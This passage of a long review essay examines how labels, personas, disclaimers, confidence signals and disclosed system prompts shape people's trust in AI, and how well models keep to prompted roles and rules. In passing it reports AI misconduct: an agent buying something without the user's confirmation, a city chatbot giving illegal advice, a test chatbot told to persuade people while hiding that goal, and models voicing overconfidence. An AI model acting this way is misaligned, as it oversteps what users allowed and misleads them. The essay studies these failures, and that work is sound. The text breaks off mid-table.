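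Asking whether a model met expectations is close to asking how good it was. The researchers reply that people answered on different scales and at different times, and that confidence concerns the user, not the model. Even so, the pattern limits what we can expect from the track-record view, which assumes that people learn from how their cases turn out. These participants seem to have learned mostly from how the session felt, and it lasted only three tasks, with no feedback on quality.

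### Copying, agreeing and borrowing

Ratings are easy to give and may not reflect how people work with a chatbot. In the letters task, the oversold group sent more messages than the undersold group, and these were shorter, closer together and mostly commands such as "Try again". The undersold group sent fewer, longer messages and more often built on the chatbot's last suggestion. The oversold group's phrases were also about twice as close to the chatbot's wording as the undersold group's (0.32 against 0.17).

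This might be over-reliance caused by overselling, but the groups differed in more than their expectations. Because the best model can't be oversold and the worst can't be undersold, two-thirds of the oversold group used the weakest models, while two-thirds of the undersold group used the strongest. Someone with a weak chatbot may send "Try again" more often because its suggestions are poor, and the comparisons of messages and copying do not adjust for this.

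On average, the matched group's models were stronger than the oversold group's and weaker than the undersold group's. If weak models alone caused the copying, the matched group should have copied more than the undersold group and less than the oversold one, but it copied least of all. This suggests that the false promise contributed to the copying, although it doesn't rule out a peculiarity of the weakest models.

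The effect also appeared in only one of the tasks. In the job-application task, all the groups stayed close to the chatbot's draft, scoring around 0.9, probably because the first draft already met the requirements. The letters task was both the last and the most open-ended, so it is unclear whether descriptions matter more when the work depends on taste or when people have been working for longer.

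A smaller experiment came closer to measuring whether people accept advice. In *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025) gave 42 students a practice job interview by video. Trained researchers scored each answer for conciseness and anxiety, then presented the scores to the students as the output of an AI. Half the students read that a graduate student had built the model from 150 interview transcripts using a simple algorithm. The other half read that it was an advanced neural network from Meta AI, trained on 63 million news articles and then on more than 100 transcripts.

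The students had scored some of their own answers before reading the description, and they scored them again after seeing the supposed AI's verdict. When a student's first score was at least five points out of 100 away from the AI's, those who believed the model was advanced moved towards its score significantly more. They also agreed more with its scores overall and with its written suggestions, and said they were more willing to apply the suggestions. Yet their answers to a trust questionnaire did not differ significantly from the other group's.

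With 21 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest difference in trust. It also made six comparisons, and under a standard correction that divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by six, only the two measures based on scores remain significant. Those two are also the closest to behaviour, so the main finding still holds.

Chu and colleagues' result favours the persuasion view. A false claim about the system changed students' judgments of their own interviews, though nothing in the output justified the difference. But the description was more informative than a cue like fluent prose or a confident tone, because a model's maker and training data ordinarily give some indication of its quality. Lee and See would call this information about process, and the students used it as the informing view says people should. They went wrong because the information was false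 and they had no way to check it.

### A chart of the AI's values

The claims in these experiments were about quality, but *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) described what an AI supposedly cared about. In the study, 149 people, roughly half in India and half in the United States, each wrote two short texts, such as an essay on a favourite food or an email asking for leave. As they typed, OpenAI's GPT-4o offered continuations of up to ten words, which they could accept with the Tab key. The researchers then measured the share of each finished text that came from the AI.

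Before writing, three of the four groups saw a bar chart of the AI's "values", such as how important it rated family, work and religion. The researchers made the chart by asking GPT-4o 15 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, several times each. One group saw only the chart, another answered the same questions about themselves before seeing it, and the third saw their own answers beside the AI's.

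In the group with no chart, 36% of the text came from the AI. The share was 24% in the group that simply saw the chart, 30% in the group that answered the questions first, and 32% in the group that saw the comparison. Gao and colleagues summarise this as an average fall of about 20%, but only the fall in the group that simply saw the chart was statistically significant, and a test across all four groups was not (p = 0.127). Their tests also seem to treat each person's two texts as if different people had written them. People who borrow heavily in one text probably do so in the next, so this would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

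If the fall is real, it might reflect calibration or general caution. Calibrated writers would refuse suggestions that pushed the AI's values on them and accept the rest. The researchers had GPT-4o classify all 21,557 suggestions that people saw against the values in the chart, and it rated most of them neutral. About 30% of suggestions supported the importance of family and about 35% the importance of leisure, but almost none touched on politics, freedom or trust in strangers, so most of the chart was irrelevant to the suggestions.

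Two other results also look like signs of caution. First, people who saw the chart did not accept significantly fewer suggestions. In the group whose use of AI text dropped most, the share accepted fell only from 8.7% to 7.7%, so being choosier can't be the main reason that group relied less on the AI. Second, the people who got the most useful information, a comparison of their own values with the AI's, changed least, which is the opposite of what the informing view predicts. The researchers suggest that the comparison may have made the AI seem more like a person, or that people found the chart too simplistic and ignored it.

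The best evidence for calibration is that, among people who saw a chart, those whose values differed more from the AI's used less of its text. Differences in social values, such as the importance of family, accounted for most of this link, and the AI's suggestions expressed social values most often. But the analysis doesn't separate Indian and American participants. Indians took 44% of their text from the AI and Americans 18%, so if their values also differed, the link could reflect nationality. The analysis also leaves out the group that saw no chart, which could show whether the link exists without one.

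On balance, the chart seems to have worked as a general caution, mostly for people who saw it without preparation. That may be what the researchers wanted in this task, because they worried that people everywhere end up writing in the same Western manner, and using more of one's own words helps with that no matter which suggestions one rejects. General caution would be a poor aim for the finance officer with 100 claims, who does worse by doubting good recommendations.

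### Experts, friends and servants

A job title also implies a relationship. *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust* (Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem, 2026) reviews several healthcare experiments on this. Nißen and colleagues (2022) found that younger people formed stronger bonds with chatbots in more distant roles, such as an expert, while older people reported better outcomes with chatbots that resembled a peer. Biro, Linder and Neyens (2023) found that users rated a "nursing student" less usable than a "nurse" or a "doctor". In another experiment, people were less likely to call an agent competent when it referred them to staff at a local hospital. Deferring to the staff may have made it seem like a subordinate. If so, a role definition that gives a human the final decision might clarify who is responsible but also lower users' opinion of the system's ability.

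Gao and colleagues cite work in which people relied more on an AI when it was presented as an expert or as a companion from their own social group. The two labels may increase reliance for different reasons, the first by suggesting competence and the second by suggesting good intentions. An accurate label would have to avoid overstating either.

In their own experiment, Degachi and colleagues conveyed the chatbot's role through style, without a title. They wrote two versions of a conversation about coffee and heart health, a "scientific" one with statistics and technical terms and a "friendly" one with jokes and emojis. In a separate check, people asked to choose a role for the chatbot picked "health expert" 28 out of 42 times for the scientific version and 11 out of 44 times for the friendly one. Style alone can therefore suggest a professional role that the deployer never stated, which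 may weaken the effect of an on-screen notice.

In the main experiment, 57 people each read one version. One of the chatbot's three answers contained an error, and each answer had two links to pages with the correct information. The participants then answered three true-or-false questions and got a small bonus for each correct answer. The researchers expected people to trust the scientific chatbot's competence more, check its answers less and repeat its mistakes more often. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the chatbot, how many questions they got right, or how they rated its competence and benevolence.

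The style did appear to affect checking. People opened the source pages more often with the friendly chatbot overall, but the pattern differed by health literacy, the ability to find and use health information. People with high health literacy checked more with the friendly version, as the researchers had expected, while people with low health literacy checked more with the scientific one, possibly because they found it hard to follow and wanted help.

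These findings rest on few people, since two-thirds of the participants clicked no links and four opened source pages more than 20 times each. The statistical method suits counts whose variance is about equal to their average, but the variance here was about 16 times the average before any adjustment, so the results are probably less certain than the reported significance levels imply. The study is also too small to show that an expert's manner has no effect on accuracy, since three questions per person give only a rough measure.

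*Building and Repairing Trust in Chatbots* (2026), a laboratory study of 132 students in Shanghai, tested a chatbot's social role over seven rounds of an investment game. In each round, the player received 100 virtual coins and decided how many to invest on the advice of a chatbot called Tobi. A person in a nearby room typed Tobi's messages. Tobi acted as a friend to half the players, using casual language and calling them "friend", and as a servant to the others, using formal, humble language and calling them "master". The researchers fixed the investments to lose money in the fourth and sixth rounds.

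Players entrusted more coins to the friend than to the servant. The researchers had expected a friend's failures to hurt more, since people might feel betrayed, but players were more likely to stay with the friend after losses, and their investments stayed fairly steady. The paper presents this as an advantage, describing friendship as a "relational buffer" against lost trust.

This result is worrying for calibration. Both groups had the same losses, so a difference in how they reacted must come from the role. In Lee and See's terms, the friend's players had poorer resolution, because their trust responded less to what happened. On the track-record view, labels should matter less as results come in, but here the role seemed to soften the effect of the results. Still, two losses in seven rounds don't prove that the advice was bad, and a player who kept investing may have been right to. The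 experiment had no correct level of investment to compare the players with, so it can't show which group trusted Tobi the right amount.

### Whether the work gets better or worse

A label can change ratings and behaviour without changing the quality of the work. Morabito and colleagues had GPT-5 score everything their participants submitted. Better models led to better work, but how the AI was described made no significant difference, which fits the track-record view best.

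The scores agreed only weakly with human judges (a correlation of about 0.30), though the judges agreed with one another no better. Such rough scoring could have missed a modest effect of the description, but it did pick up the differences between the models, so it probably would have detected a large effect.

Gao and colleagues were concerned with sameness in writing, and by that measure they found some change in results. The group that saw only the chart wrote texts that were less alike than those of the group without a chart, and about 60% of its texts contained specific personal details, compared with 39%. The other two groups that saw the chart first answered a few questions about themselves, and their texts were more alike than those of the group without a chart. This reversal makes the chart's effect hard to plan around.

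Overselling left the quality of work unchanged, while a grand description changed the students' scores. Morabito and colleagues attribute this difference to the kind of task. When someone writes with a chatbot, the chatbot produces most of the text however the person approaches it, so trust can rise without much effect on the result. When someone has to accept or reject advice, that choice determines the answer, so a label that makes people accept more advice will change how often they are right.

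A label that makes people rely more on AI can make their decisions more or less accurate. In the invented finance office, suppose the officer can't tell good recommendations from bad and follows a random half of them. She gets 70 claims in 100 right, midway between her own 65 and the assistant's 75. If the firm then renames the program from "expenses assistant" to "expenses expert" and she follows a random 80%, she gets 73 right. She is no better at judging the recommendations, and she now rejects only 20% of the wrong ones instead of half. Her accuracy rises because the program is more accurate than she is. If the program were right on only 55 claims in 100, the same change of name would take her from 60 right to 57.

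None of the five recent experiments labelled the same system "expert", "colleague" and "assistant" and measured separately how often people accepted its right and wrong advice. Degachi and colleagues came closest by including both right and wrong answers, but they varied the writing style and had few participants. There is therefore good evidence for the persuasion view's claim that descriptions change ratings, and some evidence that they change behaviour. Its further claim, that a label makes people accept more of both right and wrong advice, fits these results but is largely untested.

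## Whether stating limits and instructions makes reliance more accurate

If the informing view is right, statements more informative than a label, such as a known weakness, an accuracy rate or the instructions behind a chatbot, should make people's reliance more accurate. Researchers have tested several kinds, from a demonstration before first use to permanent small print on the screen.

### Demonstrating a weakness before use

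The skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues compared five introductions to the same system. They preregistered their hypotheses and expected that exposing the system's limitations would calibrate trust best. The 418 participants, balanced to match the UK population by sex, age and region, first learned how to recognise melanoma and read the system's display. For each lesion, the display showed a photograph, a melanoma score from 0 to 100, a reliability score, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. The reliability score measured how similar the image was to the system's training data.

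Each person then received one of the five introductions at random and rated 15 lesions. The table gives each group's average trust rating for individual predictions, calculated from the study's statistical model.

| Group | Examples in the introduction | Trust in each prediction (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| Low information | None | 67 |
| Positive examples | Two confident predictions | 70 |
| Negative examples | Two unsure predictions | 71 |
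| Full disclosure | One confident, one unsure | 71 |
| Limits | One confident, one unsure, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph can change the prediction a lot | 73 |

People who learned that a slight blur could change the result (the limits group) trusted the predictions more than people who did not, but their trust ratings differed significantly only from those of the low-information group. The limits group also estimated each prediction's accuracy to be four or five points higher than the positive-examples group did. The introductions had no reliable effect on answers to a 30-item questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole once the researchers allowed for differences between people, such as their general readiness to trust AI.

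On the persuasion view, this happened because candour makes a system look honest. But the low-information group also saw no examples, so the limits group may have just felt better informed. Comparing the limits group with the full-disclosure group is cleaner, because the full-disclosure introduction lacked only the demonstration. The two groups gave nearly the same ratings, so the demonstration seems to have had little effect in either direction.

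To measure calibration, Ventura and colleagues calculated how far each person's ratings lay from six benchmarks of the system's performance. These distances differed between the limits and low-information groups on three benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy. This is some support for the informing view, but a group can move closer to a benchmark just by rating everything a few points higher, which doesn't help anyone find the wrong predictions.

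The cases participants saw seemed to matter far more than the introduction. Each participant saw one of five fixed sets of 15 cases. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how far trust ratings lay from the benchmarks, and the introduction accounted for a further 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that hands-on experience was the strongest influence.

That conclusion is weaker than it seems, because most of the benchmarks come from the cases themselves. Suppose everyone gave every lesion a trust rating of 70. Someone whose set contained 10 correct predictions out of 15 (67%) would be about 3 points from the benchmark, and someone whose set contained 13 (87%) would be about 17 points from it. The set of cases would then explain all the variation in these distances, even though neither person had noticed any difference in accuracy. Raw trust ratings avoid this problem, and for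 them the set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction a further 5.4%, which is nearly as much.

The researchers also found no evidence that practice helped. Trust fell by about a fifth of a point per case, but the decline was no longer significant when the analysis included the introductions. They tried to track calibration from case to case, but their models did not give reliable estimates. Even on the track-record view, people would not be expected to learn much here, since only the researchers knew the correct diagnoses.

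The limitation was also hard to use. Participants might have been warier of blurred or oddly lit photographs, but they couldn't rotate a picture to see whether the prediction held up. The notice was true, but it didn't identify a recognisable group of predictions to doubt. The study is therefore evidence against the idea that any honest disclosure of limits improves judgment, but it is much weaker evidence about limits that users can spot. It also measured only ratings, so participants didn't have to accept or reject predictions.

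### Showing people a chatbot's instructions

A role definition can disclose a system's purpose as well as its weaknesses. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested how much disclosing the purpose matters when that purpose is to change people's minds. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy proposals with a chatbot that used a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade the person with facts and evidence, and not to reveal that it was trying to do so. Participants rated the policy on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation.

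Everyone talked to the same chatbot, and the researchers varied only what people saw around it:

- The control group saw an ordinary chat window.
- The label group first saw a card with the European Commission's "AI generated" badge, which explained that the other party was a chatbot. A banner repeated this above and below the conversation.
- The purpose group saw the same card with more on it. It stated that the chatbot's goal was to change their opinion, named the position it would argue for, and disclosed its instruction to hide that goal. It also quoted the first part of the chatbot's instructions word for word. The banner stated that the chatbot's instructions were to change their opinion.

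People in the control group moved 12.6 points towards the chatbot's position, and people in the label group moved 13.1. The researchers had decided in advance to treat a difference smaller than 3.7 points in either direction as negligible, and the data ruled out anything larger. The label also had no meaningful effect on how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they found it. People in the purpose group moved 6.3 points.

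Few people seem to have overlooked the label, since 98% of those who saw it remembered it afterwards, although almost 30% of the control group also "remembered" a label they had never been shown. But 98% of the control group knew that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, so the label gave people information they already had. The EU's AI Act has required chatbot providers to give this kind of notice since August 2026. These results don't support Krook's worry that such labels deepen trust, but the conversations were short and about policy, whereas he was writing mainly about therapy chatbots.

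Many people, by contrast, hadn't known the chatbot's purpose. Those who saw the disclosure were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them, and they reported arguing more with the chatbot in their heads. Their messages partly support this. About 15% of the purpose group used a phrase such as "I disagree" or "not convinced", roughly twice the share in the other groups. The purpose group also wrote slightly more messages than the control group, so they weren't resisting persuasion by leaving early.

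How much of this carries over to role definitions in general depends on which part of the disclosure caused the effect. The disclosure combined the goal, the method, the instruction to conceal the goal and a verbatim extract from the prompt, and the design can't separate their effects. An admission of concealment would probably put people on guard by itself. Most role definitions contain no such admission, because the deployer of, say, an expenses assistant has no hidden aim to disclose. The banner also reminded people of the purpose throughout the conversation, which an introduction that users read once can't do. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect may weaken as people get used to such disclosures, and that a deployer could misreport the purpose.

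A smaller shift in attitude doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate belief. The researchers used an automated procedure to extract 12,681 factual claims from the chatbot's messages and check them against the web, and it rated 95.7% of them accurate. People who discounted what the chatbot wrote were therefore mostly discounting true statements. But a campaigner who uses only true facts can still mislead by leaving out the facts on the other side, and a sensible listener would allow for that. Since a policy question has no agreed right answer, the experiment can't show whether 6.3 points was closer to the appropriate shift than 12.6. It also had too few false claims to test whether the purpose group was better at spotting them.

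Still, disclosing a purpose may work where disclosing a weakness fails. An error-prone system is wrong in some cases, and the user has to find them. A system with a persuasive aim leans the same way in every message, so users can reasonably discount all its messages equally, without having to tell the good ones from the bad. This may also explain why the chart of an AI's values had much less effect in Gao and colleagues' writing experiment, where most of the AI's suggestions had nothing to do with those values.

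### Stated accuracy and observed accuracy

The simplest limit a maker can state is an error rate. In a 2019 study that much later work builds on, Ming Yin, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and Hanna Wallach told people how accurate a machine-learning model was, then let them see how it performed. Both stated and observed accuracy affected trust, and the effect of stated accuracy depended on the accuracy people observed. Ventura and colleagues, summarising later experiments, report that observed accuracy often outweighs stated accuracy and displayed confidence, although early impressions can also anchor how people later use a system.

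It can be rational to give observed results more weight than a claimed accuracy. Suppose a maker claims that its system is right 90% of the time, a sceptical colleague thinks 70% is more realistic, and an officer then sees the system get 5 of 15 cases wrong. That record is about 20 times more likely if the sceptic is right than if the maker is. One mistake in 3 cases would be less than twice as likely if the sceptic is right. It would therefore be an overreaction to give up on the system after an early error, but the officer should no longer believe the 90% claim after those 15 cases.

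The calculation assumes that she learns the outcomes and that the 15 cases are typical, and neither assumption is safe outside a laboratory. If most of her cases were of a kind the system handles badly, her own record would be misleading and the maker's figure might be closer to the truth.

Evidence from ordinary work is consistent with the experiments but has similar limitations. *Missing Pieces* (2024) followed gig drivers using a decision aid that presented the uncertainty in its estimates differently to different groups. In a later survey, drivers' intentions to keep relying on the tool were associated with how accurate they thought its estimates had been, while their trust scores had no significant effect. The way the tool presented uncertainty did not significantly affect trust. However, the survey measured perceived accuracy and intended reliance, and some groups lost many more participants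 than others.

Even when people notice errors, they may not change what they do. *Trust and Calibration in AI-mediated Decision Support under Conditions of Risk*, a synthesis of earlier studies, concludes that drops in reported trust don't consistently lead to matching changes in reliance. Few of the studies it covers measured behaviour after a system's performance got worse, so much of the evidence on observed accuracy is still about attitudes.

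An overall accuracy rate is also the same for every case, however well people understand it. It can help an officer decide whether to use the system at all, but not which outputs to doubt.

### Confidence signals on individual cases

A signal attached to each output can make people's trust vary from case to case, which an overall rate can't. Lee and See call this quality resolution. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), participants saw how confident an AI was in each prediction and let it decide more often when its confidence was high, even when they couldn't see the prediction.

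Whether that is good depends on whether the confidence is justified. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labeled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The advice was right on 10 of the 20 puzzles, while people working alone in a pilot study had been right about 26% of the time.

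The researchers fixed the confidence labels in advance. On eight puzzles the label matched the advice, with high confidence for a right answer or low confidence for a wrong one. On seven it was mismatched, with high confidence for a wrong answer or low confidence for a right one. The other five were labeled medium confidence.

| Result | Label suited the advice | Label did not suit the advice |
|---|---|---|
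| Gain in accuracy after seeing the advice | 20 percentage points | 2 percentage points |
| Appropriate reliance (share of cases) | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Sticking to a wrong answer despite right advice | 0.54 | 6.29 |

The last two rows are ratios, and a value above 1 means that people made the mistake more often than they avoided it. The most striking ratio, 6.29, shows that when the AI was right but expressed low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer mostly kept it. By this measure, the AI's underconfidence did more harm than its overconfidence.

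Every participant saw both suitable and unsuitable labels from the same system, so the table does not compare a well-calibrated system with a badly calibrated one. Across the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label pointed the right way eight times and the wrong way seven, but people still followed it. They also rated confident advice as more useful than hesitant advice (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale), but rated suitable labels only slightly higher than unsuitable ones (2.21 against 2.09).

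This result fits both the informing view and the persuasion view. People acted on information about individual cases, and did much better when it was right. They also treated confidence as a cue and barely noticed when it was worthless. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the puzzles may explain some of the gap. No group got the advice without labels, so it is unclear whether the labels helped overall.

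An accurate confidence signal can also fail to improve decisions if the user does no better than the AI when it is unsure. In the 2020 experiment, participants working alone were right 65% of the time and the AI 75% of the time. As an invented example, suppose the AI is confident in half of cases and right on 90% of those, but right on only 60% of the rest. A user who follows it when it is confident and decides for herself otherwise will be right 77.5% of the time if she gets 65% of the unsure cases right, slightly better than always following the AI. But cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people. If she gets only 55% of the unsure cases right, her total drops to 72.5%, and she would have done better to always follow the AI. A low-confidence signal is useful when the user can do better than the AI on those cases or can pass them to someone who can.

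### How language models express uncertainty

Language models can express doubt in words, by declining to answer, or by giving a confidence rating as a number. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) compared these in one model, using situations in which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it had to give a number. It gave the top rating in almost every situation. The number was the least informative of the three in this model, though users would probably see it as the most precise.

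*Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites earlier work that attributes models' overconfidence partly to developers tuning them on people's preferences, since people prefer answers that sound more certain. If so, a firm that trains a model to please its users will tend to make the model's expressed confidence a less accurate guide to when they should rely on it.

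Where uncertainty is marked in an answer also affects how people rely on it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment with uncertainty marked at different levels of an answer. Marking individual tokens (words or pieces of words) made people agree with the AI more but did not make them better at detecting errors. Marking the relations that an answer asserted led people to click fewer links and run fewer web searches. These participants did not agree with the AI more often, but they reported relying on it more, including on its statements about its own uncertainty.

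Checking less can be sensible when the assistant signals its uncertainty well, because the user can save her effort for the doubtful parts, but it is a mistake with a model that rates itself certain four times out of five when it shouldn't. A promise in a role definition that the assistant "will tell you when it is unsure" is therefore a factual claim that needs testing. If it is false, users could check less than if the firm had promised nothing.

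### Standing disclaimers

Most chatbots permanently display a notice that AI can make mistakes. This is the easiest way to state limits, but there is little evidence that it has much effect.

One reason to doubt that stating limits makes reliance more accurate is that most people already know generative AI makes mistakes. For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 American adults in May 2025 on behalf of Google and the Ad Council, which runs public-service advertising. Seventy per cent thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, and only 2% thought it never does. Users and non-users were about equally aware. A general warning would therefore mostly repeat what people already know, much like the AI label in the persuasion experiment.

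Of the 890 respondents who gave a usable answer, 75% also said they checked results at least some of the time, and 24% said they rarely or never did. These figures are self-reported, and the survey didn't test whether a disclaimer had prompted the checking. Some respondents said they checked only when a result looked suspicious, which, as the researchers point out, misses the errors that are hard to see. A standing notice is poorly suited to correcting this habit. Others had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool.

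When respondents marked which phrases they liked or found helpful, they favoured instructions such as "double-check for accuracy" over reminders that AI makes mistakes. Kelley and colleagues recommend that firms give practical advice on checking instead of vague, repeated warnings. This is reasonable, but people liking a phrase is poor evidence that it works. In the British experiment, the disclosure that halved persuasion also made people feel colder towards the chatbot. Companies that sell chatbots also have their own reasons to prefer wording that people like.

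The respondents' questions are more telling. One asked how often AI is wrong, another asked which categories are more reliable, and others asked how to check quickly. One complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI." These people were asking for a scope statement and an error rate, the parts of a role definition that the warning "AI can make mistakes" leaves out.

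Experiments on disclaimers are few and weak. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice on finance, medicine and AI, with no disclaimer, a small one, a bold one or a banner at the top. On a 5-point scale, people rated the disclaimer's influence on them at 3.23 for the small version, 3.40 for the bold one and 3.26 for the banner, and the differences were not significant. They rated its influence at 3.12 even when there was no disclaimer. People evidently can't report how much a warning affects them, so the study casts more doubt on self-reports than on disclaimers. One participant did say that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and so increased their confidence in it, as the persuasion view predicts, but a single remark doesn't show how common that reaction is.

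Disclaimers are usually meant to get users to check an AI's answers, but researchers seldom measure whether users do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, treats scepticism, verification and reliance as separate outcomes. It lists an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis with or without its standard warning. The experiment measured whether students took the advice, which doesn't show whether they checked it, since a warning could make a student sceptical enough to ignore a correct diagnosis without checking it.

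### Which statements are worth making

The statement with the best evidence behind it tells users about a purpose they don't know and that affects every output, such as selling, campaigning or collecting data for a chatbot's owner. The evidence shows that disclosure reduces such a system's influence. The argument that this makes people's reliance more accurate depends on reasoning about one-sided advice, which the British experiment didn't test.

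For a system that merely makes mistakes, the most promising statement of limits is one that varies by case, such as a confidence signal. People act on these signals, sometimes too readily, so a firm should publish one only after checking it against results, and should check it again when the model changes. The gain will be largest where users have another way to settle doubtful cases. The finance officer, for example, might check the original receipt or ask a colleague who knows foreign travel.

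General warnings and overall accuracy rates are most useful to people still deciding whether to use a system and to the minority who don't yet know it can be wrong. They give experienced users little to act on.

Stated limits that pick out recognisable cases matter most to the informing view, but they are still the least tested kind of statement. The limits group in the skin-lesion study came closest to such a test, but its members had no practical way to apply what they learned. A fair test would warn people about an obvious category, such as foreign receipts, and measure their reliance with Schemmer and colleagues' two ratios. The firm in the example can improve its notice without waiting for that experiment. Software can usually detect a foreign currency, so the firm can show the warning beside the claims it concerns and omit it from the other 70.

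## Whether AI agents keep to their stated roles and rules

The notice on the finance officer's screen might say that the expenses assistant cites a policy clause for every objection and never contacts a claimant. Better wording can help her understand these rules, but whether the assistant follows them depends on how developers trained the model, what the system prompt contains, and what the surrounding software allows the model to do.

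### How a system prompt sets a role

A deployer sets an assistant's role in its system prompt, which might start with "You are an expenses assistant" and then state the assistant's scope, its rules and when it should pass a claim to a person. The model processes this text together with the officer's first message. Developers train models to follow such instructions and, usually, to favour them over conflicting user requests.

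System prompts do have an effect. *One Battle After Another* (2025) tests how well models follow instructions over many turns. Removing the system prompt from 50 samples reduced adherence most in Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the strongest model in the comparison, while Meta's Llama 4 did slightly better on one measure without the prompt.

An instruction only makes some replies more likely than others. The model generates its reply piece by piece from probabilities it learned in training, and no step in that process checks the finished reply against the rule. A model can therefore quote a rule correctly and break it in the next message.

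Software outside the model enforces permissions, so it can refuse an action whatever the model writes. Permissions can also fail, for instance when someone grants more access than the job needs, but a technician can inspect them without estimating how the model will behave.

Permissions can prevent some agent failures but not others, as two incidents that Rabanser and colleagues list show. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites on a person's behalf, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. A payment system that required the user's own approval could have blocked the purchase. A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice, which no permission could have prevented because giving advice was the chatbot's job.

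Some deployers add an output filter, a second program that checks each reply before the user sees it. A filter can enforce rules about wording, which permissions can't, but it is often a trained classifier and makes mistakes of its own.

### Whether an expert role improves the answers

Many system prompts include a claim about the model's ability as well as its job, as in "You are an expert in tax law". If the claim made the model's answers more accurate, the role would partly justify the trust it leads users to place in the model.

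The best-known early test found no such benefit. In *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023) gave nine openly available models 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam-style questions in subjects such as law and medicine. They tried 162 roles, from "lawyer" to "mother". None did significantly better than asking the question alone, and some did worse. Roles that matched the subject had a small advantage over those that didn't.

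Zheng and colleagues also found that accuracy would rise significantly if someone could pick the best role for each question. But with 162 roles tried on a question with four options, at least one will usually be right by luck. Their methods for picking the role automatically often did no better than choosing at random, and they concluded that the effect of a role may be largely random.

Later tests mostly agree about accuracy. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2025 tests by Basil and colleagues at the Wharton School among those that found small effects that varied by question and were hard to predict. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) reports slightly more favourable results. Expert roles usually helped or made no significant difference, but adding irrelevant details to the role could cut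 performance by almost 30 percentage points. The researchers' attempts to fix this worked only in the largest and most capable models.

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) reports that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a very short expert role and 66.3% with a long one. The researchers suggest that the role pushes the model towards following instructions and away from recalling facts. In one example, Mistral-7B correctly worked out the chance of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice (35 in 36), but got it wrong when given the role of a maths expert. The models were mostly small, so the size of the loss may not carry over to current commercial systems.

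Roles that described conduct did better in the same experiments. A "safety monitor" role raised the share of harmful requests refused on one benchmark from 53.2% to 70.9%, and the long version of the role worked better than the short one. This makes sense if a prompt can change how a model uses its training, including which requests it refuses, but can't give it expert knowledge it lacks.

Multiple-choice tests don't capture many of the things people want from an expert, such as attention to exceptions and trade-offs. Ji and colleagues therefore collected real conversations in which a user had assigned the model a role and then given it a task, and made versions of each with and without the role. They added the same checkable constraints to both versions, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. An automated judge scored answer quality against a checklist, and a fixed program checked the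 constraints. The table shows how scores changed with the role, in percentage points of each scale, for five of the eight models.

| Model | Following the constraints | Depth of expertise | Avoiding unsupported specifics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | −28.9 | +19.3 | −0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | −20.1 | +7.7 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −17.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −29.3 | +10.5 | −1.6 |
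| Llama 3.3 70B | −30.1 | +1.0 | −0.8 |

Most models gave deeper answers when given a role, even after the researchers controlled for answer length. Ji and colleagues also warn that roles lead models to add unsupported citations and statistics, but the changes on that measure are small, and two of the eight models improved slightly.

The fall in rule-following is large and appears in every model. This matters for role definitions because a prompt usually contains both a label and a set of rules, and here the label seems to have made the models less likely to follow the rules. A model playing a cardiologist may use commas because cardiologists do, even when told not to. The result might not transfer fully to deployed systems, because the role came from the user's message instead of the system prompt, and rules such as "no commas" have little to do with most jobs. A firm can easily check by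 testing whether its assistant follows its rules with and without the word "expert" in the prompt.

Roles also change how competent an answer looks. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared four ways of prompting on 1,140 questions with 38 expert roles. The overall differences in quality were small, but automated judges rated the answers with roles as more expert-sounding and better structured, though also harder to read and less direct. If users take an expert manner as a sign of accuracy, calling the AI an expert in the system prompt can raise their trust even when they never see the prompt. None of these studies tested this effect on users.

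### How often models follow their rules

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of a deployed system. It draws on a randomised trial in which young adults spent four days reflecting on their careers, either by talking to a GPT-4o chatbot or by answering written questions. The researchers compared all 17,930 messages from the trial's conversations with the system prompts behind them. Two people coded a sample by hand, and language models that matched their coding labelled the rest. The table shows the results for the trial's larger study.

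| Instruction in the system prompt | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|
| Keep replies to one or two sentences | Complied in 72% of replies |
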